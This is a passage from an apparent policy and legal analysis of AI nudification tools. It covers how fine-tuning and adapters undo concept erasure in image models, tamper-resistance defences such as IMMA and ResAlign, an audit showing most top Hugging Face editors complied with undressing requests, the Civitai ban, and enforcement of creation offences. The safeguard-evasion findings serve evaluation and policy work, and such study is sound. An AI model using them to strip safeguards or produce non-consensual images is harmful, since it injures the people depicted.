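Most papers on erasure would not warn a developer that fine-tuning can weaken it. Farashah and colleagues do not test attackers who change the weights. *Concept Acupuncturist* (2026) evaluates robustness with adversarial prompts. Xiang and colleagues trace how attacks developed from searching for words, to optimising the numbers that represent them, to probes that use no text, but none of these changes the weights. Aladawi and colleagues cite a benchmark, SPQR, for the finding that researchers have largely left harmless fine-tuning out of their evaluations. If a provider cites a published attack success rate as proof that a safeguard is adequate, that rate may no longer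 apply after a customer fine-tunes the model, even for a harmless purpose such as drawing a mascot.

### The person who adapts a model innocently

An illustrator might download a model from which the developer has erased nudity, train it on her own drawings, and publish the result for other artists. None of her drawings are sexual, and she has no reason to think she has removed a safeguard, but her version may produce nudes far more often than the one she downloaded.

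A fine-tuned model may also produce removed content when nobody asks for it. Suriyakumar and colleagues describe a model from which the concept of a car had been removed. After further training on other objects, it drew a car when asked for an aeroplane. They call this incidental resurgence, and four of the seven removal methods showed it in at least one test. The same could happen with nudity, though the experiment involved only objects.

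The illustrator would probably not be committing an offence under English law. The creation offence requires intention, so she doesn't commit it if the model produces a nude she didn't expect, and no reasonable person would think she had adapted the model for use as a generator of fake nudes. In the EU, however, if she adds an interface and puts her version on the market as a system, she is its provider and must have adequate safeguards of her own. She can't assume that the original developer's tests still apply.

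Suriyakumar and colleagues ask whether the first developer must erase a concept permanently, or whether responsibility passes to the person who unknowingly brings it back. Neither answer works well alone, because the developer can't test every later use and the person fine-tuning the model may not know there is anything to test. It would be sensible for developers to measure and publish how well their safeguards hold up under ordinary fine-tuning, and for people who publish adapted models to repeat a basic nudity check. That check costs little because the detectors are freely available.

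Companies that offer fine-tuning as a service are better placed than either. *Safety Alignment Backfires* (2024) points out that many firms let customers train a model without giving them the weights, and that this training can still weaken the safeguards. Such a firm can test each customer's model after training and filter every picture it returns. Screening the customer's training pictures for nudity isn't enough, because training on harmless pictures can also weaken the safeguards.

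### Defences that anticipate the retraining

Some developers of safeguards try to build in tamper resistance by simulating the later training while they edit the model. Zheng and Yeh's method, IMMA, does this with two nested goals:

find θ that maximises L(θ, φ*), where φ* = the φ that minimises L(θ, φ)

- θ stands for the weights that the developer will release.
- φ stands for the weights that a later user trains, such as an adapter.
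- L is the error on pictures of the prohibited concept, so a low value means that the model has learned it.

For the inner goal, a simulated abuser trains φ to draw the concept as well as possible. For the outer goal, the developer changes θ so that the abuser's best effort still turns out badly. The program alternates between the two, so the developer is in effect looking for a starting point from which the concept is hard to learn.

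In the test with parachutes and petrol pumps, IMMA kept recognition of the erased object at 2.2% after retraining, compared with 45.5% without IMMA. It helped less with nudity, where exposed body parts returned to about 20% of the original model's level instead of 40%. IMMA also sharply reduced recognition of the nine objects that the developer had wanted to keep, from 70.6% to 49.3%. Zheng and Yeh acknowledge this drop, and they designed and mainly tested IMMA for one concept at a time.

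ResAlign adds the damage from later training to the usual erasure goal. It looks for weights θ that minimise

H(θ) + α · R(θ) + β · [H(θ_FT) − H(θ)]

H measures how well the model makes sexual images, R measures how far its harmless images differ from the original model's, and θ_FT is the model's weights after simulated fine-tuning. α and β set how much each concern counts. Suppose one candidate scores 0.10 on H before fine-tuning and 0.60 after, while another scores 0.15 and 0.20. Ordinary erasure would select the first. With β = 1, and leaving out the R term because it is equal for both, ResAlign's total is 0.60 for the first and 0.20 for the second, so it selects the second.

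Following every step of the simulated training would take too much memory, so ResAlign assumes that fine-tuning ends near where it began and calculates the effect from that end point. It also varies the simulated user's pictures and training method from one round to the next. Most of the reduction in sexual content came from this variation. In the team's tests on DreamBench++, sexual content appeared in 22.7% of generated pictures without any of these additions and in 18.3% with the calculation alone. Varying the user's pictures lowered it to 3.2%, and also varying the training method lowered it to 1.9%.

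Li, Gu and colleagues also argue that their extra term steers the model towards a flat region, in which small changes to the weights have little effect on how harmful the model is. Earlier methods may have left the model at a point where almost any change to the weights makes it more harmful again. This is a plausible explanation for the results with harmless pictures, which change the weights only a little. A flat region is less reassuring against someone who is prepared to change them a lot.

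Their results fit that reading. ResAlign also worked on four other models, keeping sexual content below 9% after harmless training. When the team mixed sexual pictures into the new training data, the rate rose for every method, including ResAlign. Once a fifth of the pictures were sexual, most of the other methods came close to the unprotected model's rate, while ResAlign stayed clearly lower. ResAlign therefore makes abuse harder, but the team argues for it mainly as a way to protect innocent users.

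An earlier defence by Pan and colleagues tried to separate clean and harmful images inside the model, so that learning one would interfere with the other. In the comparison by Li, Gu and colleagues, the stronger version of this defence let sexual content rise from 7.9% to 24.7% after harmless training. It also made image quality much worse, with an FID of 47.2 against 16.9 for the original model.

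*Meta-Unlearning on Diffusion Models* (2024) proposes a more drastic method, which also simulates later training but prepares the model so that harmless concepts related to the erased one break down when somebody tries to restore the erased concept. An abuser should end up with a model that does many other things badly. Aladawi and colleagues object that this damage affects legitimate users as well as malicious ones.

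Aladawi and colleagues' own alternative, Projected Gradient Unlearning, identifies directions in the weights that matter for things that look like the erased concept, such as pearls and marbles for a golf ball, and continues the erasure without moving along them. It does not simulate an attacker, and it takes about six minutes, compared with two hours for Meta-Unlearning. Under later training, it protected against the return of Van Gogh's style, where Meta-Unlearning failed, but only delayed the return of golf balls, where Meta-Unlearning succeeded. Aladawi and colleagues write in places that their method ensures that later training cannot undo the erasure, but the golf ball result contradicts this. The method restricts only the developer's own updates, and a later user can train the model without that restriction.

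In November 2026, Li, Wang and colleagues published *Model Immunization Cannot Reliably Protect Models from Harmful Adaptation*, which tested IMMA and three other defences against training that differed from what each was designed to resist. Protection fell substantially and sometimes disappeared. Their score is the percentage by which a defence reduces a retrained model's resemblance to an artist's style. For one artist, IMMA's score fell from 23.6 to −1.5, which means that the protected model learned the style slightly better than an unprotected one. The average score of a defence covering several artists at once fell from 20.8 to −5.3. CLAMP, a newer method, did better in some tests, and in one of them its score for one artist fell only from 37.2 to 31.9. Preparing a defence in advance for some of the variations did not make it reliable.

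These image tests used painting styles, so they don't measure how quickly nudity returns, and ResAlign was not among the four methods. But ResAlign's own figures suggest the same weakness, since it barely worked without varied simulations. A developer can simulate only a limited variety of fine-tuning, and the person who downloads the model chooses afterwards how to fine-tune it. Even papers that set out to slow relearning report such failures. *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* (2026) reports that its retrained image models closely resembled the original, and that its method was about as vulnerable as older ones under a common training algorithm.

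### Is an adapter a "significant technical modification"?

The EU ban applies to a general-purpose image system only if users can get prohibited pictures from it without "significant technical modification". Suppose a company removes an image editor's ability to generate nudity before publishing it. A stranger trains an adapter that restores this ability and uploads the file. A teenager installs the adapter in a few clicks and uses the editor to make a fake nude image of a classmate. The teenager and the stranger may both have broken the law. Whether the company also broke it depends partly on whether adding the adapter was a significant modification.

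Installing an adapter arguably modifies the model, because the adapter changes what the model computes and a user can merge it permanently into the weights. Installation is easy only because a stranger has already done the technical work of choosing the pictures and training the adapter, which is where the new ability comes from. On this view, the law should consider how much the system has changed, regardless of who did the work.

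Legal certainty supports this view. If a stranger's upload could make the safeguard easy to bypass, a company's lawful release might become banned even though the company had done nothing. And if, as the evidence on retraining suggests, no developer can reliably stop an adapter from restoring nudity, treating adapters as insignificant could make it very hard to publish any capable image model. The regulation's allowance for open-source developers suggests that legislators didn't intend that.

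One can argue that using the adapter was not a significant modification. The ban depends on what users can get from a system and what they have to do to get it. The teenager trained nothing, wrote no code and didn't need to understand model weights. Adapter files are also tiny compared with the models they change. Many image programs treat adapters as an ordinary feature, and developers advertise how easily people can customise their models. It would be odd for a company that promotes adapters as simple to tell a regulator that they are significant modifications.

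The purpose of the ban supports the same conclusion. Most people who make these images never train a model themselves. If installing someone else's file always counted as a significant modification, a developer could comply with the law by using an erasure that survives only 20 steps of training, even though one skilled person would then remove it for everyone. The provider has to consider foreseeable ways around a safeguard, and adapters for sexual content are highly foreseeable, since Civitai listed tens of thousands of adapted models of that kind for the first Stable Diffusion.

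This reading does not automatically outlaw open models, because the ban applies only if the system also lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards. A company could lose the argument about adapters and still comply if it had filtered its data, erased what remained, tested the result against retraining and responded to reports of abuse. These steps may not be enough, however, because the text also expects safeguards to prevent the output "reliably", and no defence tested so far clearly does so against a determined user.

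The better test is probably what the developer could foresee at release. If working adapters already exist, for instance because the new model accepts those made for its predecessor, installing one is part of how people will use the product, and the developer should have to plan for it. If none exist, the developer would need evidence of how much work it takes to make the first one, which is what tamper resistance measures. A safeguard would be hard to defend if it fails after a few minutes of training on a home computer, and much easier to defend if removing it takes specialist skill and weeks of computing. If adapters appear later, the developer would still have a duty to correct reported misuse, even if the original release was lawful.

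Harmless adapters are the most difficult case for developers. A user who installs an adapter trained on watercolours isn't trying to get round a safeguard, and is using the model as its developer intended. If the model starts producing nudity again anyway, the developer can hardly call the adapter a significant technical modification without saying the same of every ordinary customisation. The developer also can't argue that a third party supplied the sexual content, because the watercolours contained none and the ability to produce it was already in the released weights.

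## Where people obtain the tools

Further training can undo most safeguards in a downloaded model, but most people who make synthetic intimate images rely on adapters, websites and apps that others have made. The companies that host the files, list the apps and process the payments could therefore hinder much of this use, unless users go elsewhere.

### Few makers, many users

Hawkins and colleagues made the fullest count of published models of real people. In one of their two methods, they collected all 34,439 models on the sharing site Civitai that uploaders had tagged "Celebrity" by December 2024. Users had downloaded these models 14.9 million times since November 2022. Nearly all of the models were meant to produce photorealistic pictures of identifiable people.

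The team then searched Civitai and Hugging Face for models with Stable Diffusion or Flux in their names, left out those with few downloads, and labelled the remaining 15,349 by hand from their names and descriptions. Just over 2,000 depicted real people. Of these, 96% targeted women, and those models accounted for 98% of the downloads.

Only 2,804 people had uploaded the models tagged "Celebrity", an average of about 5,300 downloads per uploader. A few thousand people therefore did the skilled work for a much larger number who only had to install a file. Half of the uploaders contributed one model each, while one contributed 975. The people depicted weren't all famous, and one had fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers.

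These figures don't measure how often people used the models to make sexual images. For ethical reasons, Hawkins and colleagues generated no pictures and relied on what uploaders had written. Uploaders tagged 14.5% of the models "sexy" but only 0.2% "nude". They had reason to be discreet because Civitai prohibited sexual depictions of real people. In practice the rule applied to the sample pictures on a model's page, so an uploader who chose modest samples could still publish a model capable of making much more explicit images.

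Ready-made services seem to reach more people than downloads do. Graphika counted over 24 million unique visitors to these services in a single month of 2023. The 14.9 million downloads average about 570,000 a month, and one enthusiast may download dozens of models. These figures are better evidence about the number of users than about the number of images, because some visitors will have left without making any, and one person with a downloaded model can make thousands. Nobody can count the images made on home computers. Local use is probably most important among people who make child abuse images, since the IWF found them warning one another against cloud services.

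### The audit of Hugging Face

Hugging Face is the main site for sharing open-weight models. In July 2026 it hosted over 2.9 million models and 1.5 million "Spaces", which are demonstrations that let a visitor use a model through a web page without downloading or installing anything. The model may be open-weight, but a Space runs it on a company's computers, where somebody could filter the requests.

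For *Unmoderated by Design*, an AI Forensics audit, Bouchaud and Semenzin (2026) tested the nine models behind the image-editing Spaces that Hugging Face ranked highest on 25 June. They gave each model a picture of a clothed woman with one short, direct request to undress her, and seven complied. The woman was AI-generated, so, as with Mantzarlis's tests, the results can't prove a breach of any consent rule.

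Nine tools are a very small sample. Even if the researchers had picked them at random, seven successes would be consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 40% to 97%. They picked the most prominent tools instead, so the result is a poor estimate for the whole site but a good guide to what a newcomer would find first.

Bouchaud and Semenzin also collected up to 100 of the most-liked Spaces for each of 14 tasks, and used a language model to review the source code of those that output images or video. Only 3% checked the output, and none checked the prompt or the uploaded photograph. The review covered nearly 500 Spaces, according to a letter from Senator Margaret Hassan published by the US Congress's Joint Economic Committee (2026), so about 15 checked their output.

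The language model may have misread some of the code. It also couldn't detect filters on another company's servers if a Space sent its requests there. But most of the developers who checked outputs used the free filter that comes with Stable Diffusion, so technical difficulty doesn't explain why so many others had no check.

### What visitors asked for

To find out how people used such tools, Bouchaud and Semenzin published image-editing Spaces that logged each request and returned an error message instead of an image. In a week they collected 1,081 distinct submissions in 33 languages. They classified the submissions with a model that processes both text and images, and checked a subset by hand.

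| Type of request | Share | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual | 73% of all requests | 790 |
| To undress or sexualise the person in the uploaded picture | 83% of sexual requests | 655 |
| The same, where that person was a woman | 95% of the row above | 620 |
| Sexual and aimed at a minor | 6.7% of sexual requests | 53 |

About 61% of all requests therefore sought to undress or sexualise someone in a picture. This figure is closer than the headline 73% to what the laws target, but some of the people in the pictures may have been AI-generated, and some users may have uploaded pictures of themselves. The figure for minors is also uncertain, because AI Forensics gave it as "up to 4.5% of cases" in a follow-up note without explaining the change.

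To protect users' privacy, the researchers recorded no accounts or internet addresses, so they can't say how many people sent the requests. Someone who gets an error message may well reword the request and try again, and each new wording would count separately.

Bouchaud and Semenzin's figure of 73% describes a few unfiltered editors in one week and can't be applied to Hugging Face as a whole. They call it a lower bound for Spaces of this kind because they hadn't advertised theirs as sexual, but that claim is doubtful. Stan (2026), in *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds*, notes that Google's Gemini and OpenAI's ChatGPT refuse this kind of request. People who want to remove a background can use those services, so unfiltered editors may attract a disproportionate share of the users those services turn away.

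The audit gives firmer evidence about who the targets are. Recognisable people appeared in only 3.6% of the requests, and visitors to the Spaces mostly uploaded pictures of people who are not well known. The models that Hawkins and colleagues counted, by contrast, mostly depict people with some public following. This difference fits the shift from adapters to image editors.

### Hugging Face's response

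Hugging Face's rules prohibit sexual content made without the explicit consent of the people shown. WIRED reported that the company hadn't answered numerous questions about how it enforces the rules. Some pages promoting nudification services disappeared after the magazine got in touch, though it couldn't determine whether its questions were the reason.

According to Hassan's letter, the company reportedly acknowledged a "gap" in the safeguards that some developers of image-editing tools adopt, and said it was working on the problem. It also reportedly said it was technically unable to filter prompts or scan outputs across the whole platform. Hassan asked for an explanation and the number of Spaces the company had removed by 20 August. In France, Sarah El Haïry, the High Commissioner for Children, referred the findings to the European Commission, the media regulator Arcom and Pharos, the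 state's reporting service for illegal online content, according to Clubic's *Hugging Face confronté au problème des modèles IA* (2026).

The technical objection has some merit. Spaces run whatever code their creators write, so Hugging Face can't insert a single filter that covers all of them. AI Forensics replied in August that the company could test the tools instead of monitoring every request. *Automated Detection of NCII Capability* (Bouchaud and Faddoul, 2026) describes a program that submits a picture to a Space and checks whether the result is sexual and still shows the same face. It checks the face because a nude image of an invented person isn't abuse.

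About 46 (83%) of the 55 image-editing Spaces trending at the time used a common framework that lets a program operate them automatically. The prototype found several that could undress people in images.

Bouchaud and Faddoul give no error rates. They concede that the method depends on an arbitrary threshold for how similar two faces must be, and that it misses sexualised pictures of clothed people and of celebrities whom a model can draw without a photograph. A developer could also change a Space after it passes the test. Even so, regular tests of the most popular editors would cover the tools that most newcomers find, and Hugging Face could require a filter on any that failed. Such tests wouldn't stop all abuse, but they largely rebut the claim that nothing practical can be done.

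Responsibility is also hard to assign. TechRepublic's *Hugging Face Deepfake Tests Raise New Risks for AI Procurement* (2026) notes that the platform, the model's publisher, the app's developer and the company that runs the model may all be different parties. A woman who finds that someone has used a Space to make a fake nude image of her is unlikely to know which of them to contact. Hassan asked Hugging Face to explain each party's role and how victims can report a tool.

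### Civitai's ban and the copies

In May 2025, under pressure from payment processors, Civitai announced that it would remove all models of real people. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reports that University of Zurich researchers Laura Wagner and Eva Cetinic counted at least 50,000 deletions. That fits the earlier count by Hawkins and colleagues, who found 34,439 such models at the end of 2024 and almost 2,400 new ones that December.

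The payment companies had power over Civitai but very little over the people who made the models, who earned too little from them for a card company's objection to make them stop. Users could tip the makers through the site, but Hawkins and colleagues calculated that all the tips for these models came to about $1,500, or roughly four cents a model.

Civitai gave uploaders a short period before it deleted the models, and users organised on the chat service Discord to save them. Hundreds of people joined, and some shared software for uploading files to Hugging Face in batches. By July, 404 Media had found more than 5,000 of the deleted models there. The archivists had given them names such as "Test model", so searching Hugging Face for a celebrity's name wouldn't find them. People who knew about the archive could look them up in a separate index.

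Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* reports that the publication sent Hugging Face a list of addresses for some of the copies, and the company removed some of the models but left others online. A few accounts had uploaded much of the collection, and the company didn't ban the prolific uploaders Transformer had identified. A spokesperson said its team was always working to identify content that broke the rules, and invited people to report more. A year later, the researcher Benjamin Shultz told WIRED that dozens of models naming real people were still on the site.

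The ban is the best available test of whether removing tools only moves them elsewhere. The 5,000 copies suggest that about one in ten of the 50,000 or more deleted models reappeared on Hugging Face within roughly two months. Use may have fallen by less than 90%, though. The archivists may have saved the most popular models first, so a tenth of the models could account for a much larger share of the downloads. People who had already downloaded a model could also keep using it, and there may be further copies on other sites.

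However, a copy under a meaningless name is much less useful to a casual user than the original was. The ban also stopped new models from appearing on Civitai. An archive of old models can't replace these, because adapters often don't work with newer base models and people who become famous later aren't in the archive.

404 Media and Transformer reported how many models had moved, but not how many people downloaded them. In December 2024, before the ban, the models of real people that Hawkins and colleagues had identified on Hugging Face were downloaded about 78,000 times a month. A similar count after the ban would help to show how far use moved.

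A host's rules can also lead a developer to stop sharing a tool publicly. In a discussion on the code-sharing site GitHub, a developer of face-swapping software objected to a new policy and said he would supply his latest work only to "VIP customers". GitHub's staff replied that he could keep it public if he made a few changes. Carrying out his threat would have made the software harder for researchers to study, but it would also have limited who else could get it.

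### When a host is liable

British ministers aimed the tool offence, section 66I, at the people and companies who design and supply nudification tools and profit from them, as Hanson and Levitt (2026), in *Letter from Lord Hanson and Baroness Levitt to Lord Davies*, explained. A site that stores other people's files is a less obvious target. Section 66K, which the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* introduced alongside the offence, exempts an internet service provider that stores a generator of fake intimate images for a user if:

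- the user wasn't acting under the provider's authority or control;
- the provider didn't know, when the user supplied the file, that it was or contained such a generator;
- the provider promptly removes the file or blocks access to it once it does know.

The Act defines an internet service provider as anyone who provides access to the internet or a service over it, so the exemption can cover a model-sharing site as well as a broadband company.

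Under this rule, Hugging Face would be protected while it stored a file called "Test model" without knowing what it was. If someone then sent the company the file's address and evidence that its maker intended it for making nudes of an actress, the company would have to act promptly to keep the exemption. The Act doesn't define "promptly", but it does set a deadline for the images themselves. Osborne Clarke's *Tandem laws expand UK online safety regime* (2026) describes a separate duty on platforms to take down intimate images within 48 hours, with personal criminal liability for failing to comply.

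Because the exemption depends on what a host knows and doesn't require it to look for anything, hosts have a reason not to look. A company that runs the kind of automated test AI Forensics proposes will learn about tools that it must then remove, while one that waits for complaints can truthfully say it didn't know. Losing the exemption doesn't make a host guilty, because prosecutors would still have to show that a reasonable person would think the host supplied the file for making such images. But a host that has ignored a specific complaint is in a much weaker position.

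General-purpose editors are harder to fit into the rule. Hugging Face learned from the audit that popular editors could undress people, but that is different from knowing that they are "for" undressing people, and a host could argue that it knew only of misuse. The exemption in section 66K(5) covers "storing information". When Hugging Face also runs the program in a Space and delivers the picture, a court might decide that the exemption doesn't extend that far.

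The EU's Digital Services Act also relies on notices and removal for content that users upload, and it requires risk assessments from the largest platforms. The EU ban on nudification systems applies to whoever provides the system, which for a Space would probably be the person who published it. The ban covers AI systems in general, and a Space with a working interface looks like one, so Stan overstates the gap in arguing that the ban will miss tools like these because they aren't apps. But the publisher may be anonymous, which makes the host's cooperation more important.

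### App stores and search engines

On 2 December, the day the ban took effect, the European Commission sent requests for information under the Digital Services Act to Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta, but not to Hugging Face. It asked whether they had properly assessed the risk that nudification apps on their services fuel gender-based violence, and what they were doing to stop users, including minors, from downloading illegal apps. The requests are an early step and don't mean that the Commission has found a breach.

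The Commission says that app stores are "often the main way" people reach these apps and that search engines are another route, but it gives no figures. If that is right, the two companies that run the main app stores could cut off much of the supply to phones. They already review apps before listing them, which Hugging Face doesn't appear to do for Spaces. Reviewers can reject an app that openly offers to undress people, but will find it harder to spot one that presents itself as a photo editor. A researcher at the Institute for Strategic Dialogue told WIRED that some innocent-looking apps include undressing functions, so reviewers would have to test apps as well as read their descriptions.

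App stores also have no control over websites such as those Mantzarlis examined, because people can open them in a phone's browser. Search engines matter more for these sites, at least for people who don't already know an address.

### Less use, or the same use elsewhere

Measured effects of closures and restrictions are scarce, and most of the figures concern supply.

| Measure | Observed effect | What the figures leave out |
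|---|---|---|
| Civitai removes models of real people (2025) | At least 50,000 deleted, over 5,000 copied to Hugging Face | Downloads and images made afterwards |
| X limits Grok's public image generation to paying users (2026) | The number of images fell sharply | Private use, and moves to other tools |
| MrDeepFakes, a site for sharing fake sexual videos, closes (2025) | One major outlet disappears | Whether people made fewer fakes |
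| Search engines remove links to pirated works | Legal sales rise by 11–14% | Anything about intimate images |

The closure of MrDeepFakes suggests that closing a single site may not achieve much. Indicator's *Nonconsensual nude generators had another banner year* counts the closure as progress in limiting the spread of fake nudes, but reports that the tools for making them are still "as entrenched as ever". Closing an outlet for finished videos doesn't stop someone who wants a picture of one particular woman and may never publish it.

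The argument for making these tools harder to use depends on who uses them. People who upload a photograph to a free web page are using a method that takes no skill and almost no time. Some of them will give up if the page blocks the request, especially if the next one requires a payment card or an installation. The fall in Grok's output after X introduced a charge and the piracy figures are both consistent with this, though neither proves it.

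The main objection is that these users have plenty of substitutes. Someone who can no longer find an adapter of an actress can upload her photograph to an image editor, and if that editor blocks the request, they can try another. A count of re-uploaded models doesn't include people who switch tools in this way. Civitai's ban came just as good image editors were making adapters of particular people less necessary, so even a complete removal might have prevented fewer images than it would have two years earlier.

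Restrictions are therefore most likely to reduce use if they apply to the main routes at the same time. If only Hugging Face filters its Spaces, visitors can search for a nudification site. If search engines also stop listing those sites, app stores reject the apps, and card companies refuse the payments, a casual user has to make a real effort to get a tool. None of this affects people who already have a model on their own computer, and free tools don't depend on card payments. But if most users rely on ready-made services, as the available counts suggest, these companies can affect more of them than any change to a model's weights could.

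Researchers could measure the effect of the EU ban by comparing visits to the largest nudification sites from EU countries, before and after the ban starts on 2 December, with visits from countries that have no such ban. They would have to account for VPNs, which make a visitor in Germany appear to be somewhere else, and for sites that reopen under new names. Repeating the decoy experiment on several platforms would show whether users move to another service when one blocks them.

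## Whether a ban on creation can work when models run at home

Hosting sites, app stores and card companies can make nudification tools harder to find, but they have no hold over someone who already runs an image model on their own computer. In England that person commits a crime by making a synthetic intimate image, but a sceptic would argue that such a law can't work:

1. Capable models are public, and nobody can recall the copies.
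2. Someone who uses a model at home leaves no record with a third party.
3. Users can remove the safeguards in a model's weights.
4. A law fails if the authorities can neither prevent nor detect the act it forbids.

The first and third premises rule out prevention, and the second rules out detection. If the fourth is also true, the creation offence fails wherever people run their own models. Anyone who defends the offence has to show that a premise is false, or true only in a weaker form that doesn't support the conclusion.

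### Copies that nobody can recall

The first premise is plainly true of models that developers have already released. But adapters made for an old model often don't work with a newer one, so if developers stopped publishing capable models without lasting safeguards, the supply of good tools would slowly shrink. The sceptic can reply that an old model doesn't get worse. A fake nude that could fool somebody's employer in 2026 will probably still do so in 2036. The ageing of released models therefore offers little protection against fake still pictures, and somewhat more against video and other things that old models do badly.

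The third premise matters mainly for future models, because many existing ones have no safeguard to remove. It holds for now, because no defence tested so far clearly withstands determined attempts to retrain the model. Most makers couldn't retrain a model themselves, but they can install an adapter that someone else has published.

So the law can't make it impossible to create these images at home. But the first and third premises have no bearing on how many of the people who could make an image will do so.

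### What a home computer records

The second premise is accurate but incomplete. Software on a home computer needn't report anything to anyone, but the finished picture and the photograph it came from often remain on the device, where police can find them.

Enfield Dispatch's *Enfield man jailed for creating explicit images of women and children* (2026) describes such a case. Zafer Dogan secretly photographed women and children in London, often from a bedroom window above a playground, and used AI to turn the pictures into sexual images. Police arrested him in July after receiving information about his online activity. He tried to discard his phone as he ran, but a police dog helped recover it. The phone held about 1,800 indecent images of children and extreme pornographic images, and investigators also found that he had taken more than 5,000 pictures of women and girls in public places.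 In September a judge sentenced him to two years and four months in prison.

The evidence was on Dogan's phone, whatever software he used. But the case also supports the sceptic's argument, because the police suspected offences involving indecent images of children and weren't looking for fake nudes of adults. Dogan pleaded guilty to making indecent images of children.

That difference affects what police may search. Under the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984, officers can normally get a warrant to search a home only for an indictable offence, meaning one that a Crown Court jury can try. Section 66E is not indictable. If a woman suspects that her neighbour has made fake nudes of her but has never seen one, the police may therefore have no power to search his home. But if they are already searching it lawfully for something else, they can seize evidence of any offence.

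The second premise is therefore true only of people who make these images at home, tell nobody and commit no more serious offence. The police have little reason to search for the images in such cases, and often no power to do so. Nobody knows how many makers fit that description. Some will boast to friends, and others will be discovered by a partner who shares their computer.

### Four meanings of "work"

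Few people apply the fourth premise to other laws. Men who hide cameras in bathrooms often escape detection, but few people conclude that secret filming should be legal. The sceptic can answer that police catch enough of these men to worry the others. A law that police almost never enforce against the conduct it mainly targets may be worse than useless, since it lets a government claim to have acted, and officers might use it only against people they already dislike. These are real risks, but predicting that they would follow a ban requires evidence.

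The premise also depends on what the law is for, since saying a ban on creation "works" could mean any of four things.

| What "work" means | Evidence that would show it |
|---|---|
| Preventing creation | Tests in which newcomers try to find and run a suitable tool, and fewer succeed than before |
| Deterring it | Anonymous surveys before and after the ban, compared with places that have none |
| Punishing it when found | The share of known cases that end in conviction, with unshared images counted separately |
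| Declaring it wrong | Changes in what people consider acceptable, and in how police, schools and employers treat complaints |

The creation offence can do little to limit people's ability to make these images, because a threat of punishment doesn't change what software can do. The rules for developers, hosts and app makers are meant to limit that ability. Someone can believe that the offence will prevent almost nothing and still think, without contradiction, that it is worth having.

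### Charges and convictions

The best figures on enforcement in England and Wales cover all image-based abuse, including taking and sharing real pictures. They come from #NotYourPorn's *Super-complaint*, a formal complaint about systemic failings in policing that the campaign group submitted in October 2026 with the Centre for Women's Justice and the law firm Leigh Day. Across 39 police forces, the charging rate in 2025 was 4.5%, and in some forces it was below 1%. Home Office data show 569 charges in 2025/26, but the creation offence took effect less than two months before that year ended, so the total is almost no guide to how often prosecutors use it.

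The Revenge Porn Helpline received almost 25,000 reports in 2025. Comparing that number with the 569 charges exaggerates the failure, because many people who contact a helpline never go to the police. In the campaigners' survey, 44% of survivors had not gone to the police. Of those who had, 65% described problems with how officers gathered evidence. Almost 80% of 23 detailed case studies involved such problems, including failures to interview suspects or examine their devices. People with a bad experience are more likely to answer a survey like this, but that can't explain the low charging rate, which comes from police data.

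These figures partly weaken the sceptic's case. In most reported cases somebody had presumably seen the image or received a threat, so untraceable home computers can't be the main reason that so few led to a charge. Officers could do better by examining the devices of suspects whom victims have already named. But a force that seldom brings charges when a victim hands over the evidence is unlikely to discover an image that only its creator has seen. The campaigners want consistent national guidance for police. A week after their complaint, the Home Office's *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026) gave officers guidance on the tool offence.

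In several prosecutions described by the press or lawyers, the images had reached other people. Police in Hampshire learned of one website in January 2024, when a woman reported that somebody had uploaded doctored pictures from her wedding day, according to 2KBW's *Defendant jailed for sharing hundreds of doctored intimate images of women* (2026). The man responsible had shared hundreds of images of women he knew, including more than 100 of her. In Australia, William Yeates was the first person prosecuted under the 2024 federal law. Mamamia's *'I was not yours to expose.'* (2026) reports that he had altered a teenager's graduation photograph and distributed the material through several X accounts. She told the court that she had first seen the real photograph on a pornographic website.

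The first sentence under the US Take It Down Act was much heavier, at 15 years. Cole (2026) reports in *First ‘Take It Down Act’ Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars* that James Strahler's crimes also involved real sexual images and threats of violence against numerous victims. The Act's maximum for publishing a fake of an adult is two years, so his sentence doesn't show what someone would get for a deepfake alone.

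Penman (2026), in *How the law is catching up with AI 'deepfakes'*, regards enforcement in an anonymous digital world as the real test of the English law. Anonymity is mostly a problem with images that people post. When someone creates an image privately on a laptop at home, the difficulty is that nothing leads police to the laptop. If they do find it, they usually have a good idea who owns it.

South Korea has made far more use of its law. According to its National Police Agency, officers arrested 682 people for deepfake sex crimes in 2024, 548 of them teenagers. Volt Europa's *Ending digital violence*, a political party's policy paper, cites the country as proof that effective enforcement is "entirely possible". It credits special training for officers and recommends police units that monitor the platforms where people share such images. These methods find images that someone has posted.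 For most of 2024, making a sexual fake was a crime in South Korea only if the maker meant to distribute it. The arrests therefore show that police can identify many offenders once images circulate, but they are poor evidence of whether police can catch people who keep the images to themselves.

### Whom the threat of punishment might deter

Suppose that one in a thousand people who make an illegal image served the English maximum of six months. The average penalty across all thousand would be less than five hours in prison. With South Korea's maximum of seven years, it would still be under three days. Longer sentences can't deter many people if hardly anyone expects the police to find out.

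The calculation leaves out people who obey a law because it is the law, and people for whom any conviction would be a disaster. It also treats all makers alike, although their reasons differ. In a Scottish case, Callum Brooks altered two pictures of a woman he had known at school and sent them to his friends, according to the BBC's *Man sent friends nude deepfakes of woman from high school*. Brooks said he wanted to show what the software did. STV News' *Man created deepfake naked images of school friend using AI* reports that prosecutors accepted there was no sexual element and that the court fined him. The Hampshire offender, by contrast, accompanied his pictures with violent sexual fantasies about the women in them.

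A ban could deter someone who makes synthetic intimate images to impress friends, even if police never search a home, because a friend who sees them might object or report him. Someone who makes them out of private sexual interest doesn't need to show them to anyone, so he runs much less risk. His case is the strongest one for sceptics of a ban, and threatening him convincingly would require the most intrusive policing.

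Defendants' explanations in court are weak evidence of motive because defendants have good reason to claim an innocent one, but judges may still accept them. IBTimes UK's *Australian Man Who Made Deepfake Porn of Teenage Girl Avoids Jail* (2026) reports that the judge found "no malicious motive" and did not jail Yeates, a law student who was 18 at the time of the offences. Yeates had told the court that his actions were "repulsive". His victim described them as a deliberate choice to strip away her dignity. Motive is irrelevant to guilt under section 66E, but it can still affect the sentence in England.

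Comparing countries gives a rough test of whether deepfake laws deter people. Shultz found that members of parliament in EU countries with a specific law on deepfakes were no less exposed to deepfake pornography than members elsewhere. Shultz attributes this to poor enforcement rather than bad policy, but the data can't separate those explanations. Someone in one country can easily target a politician in another, and a legislature may have passed its law because its members were already targets. Some of the laws also don't cover creation. Italy's offence, from October 2025, punishes only distribution, and only if the victim complains. The result is discouraging for those laws but doesn't test a ban on private creation.

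### Time limits and deletion orders

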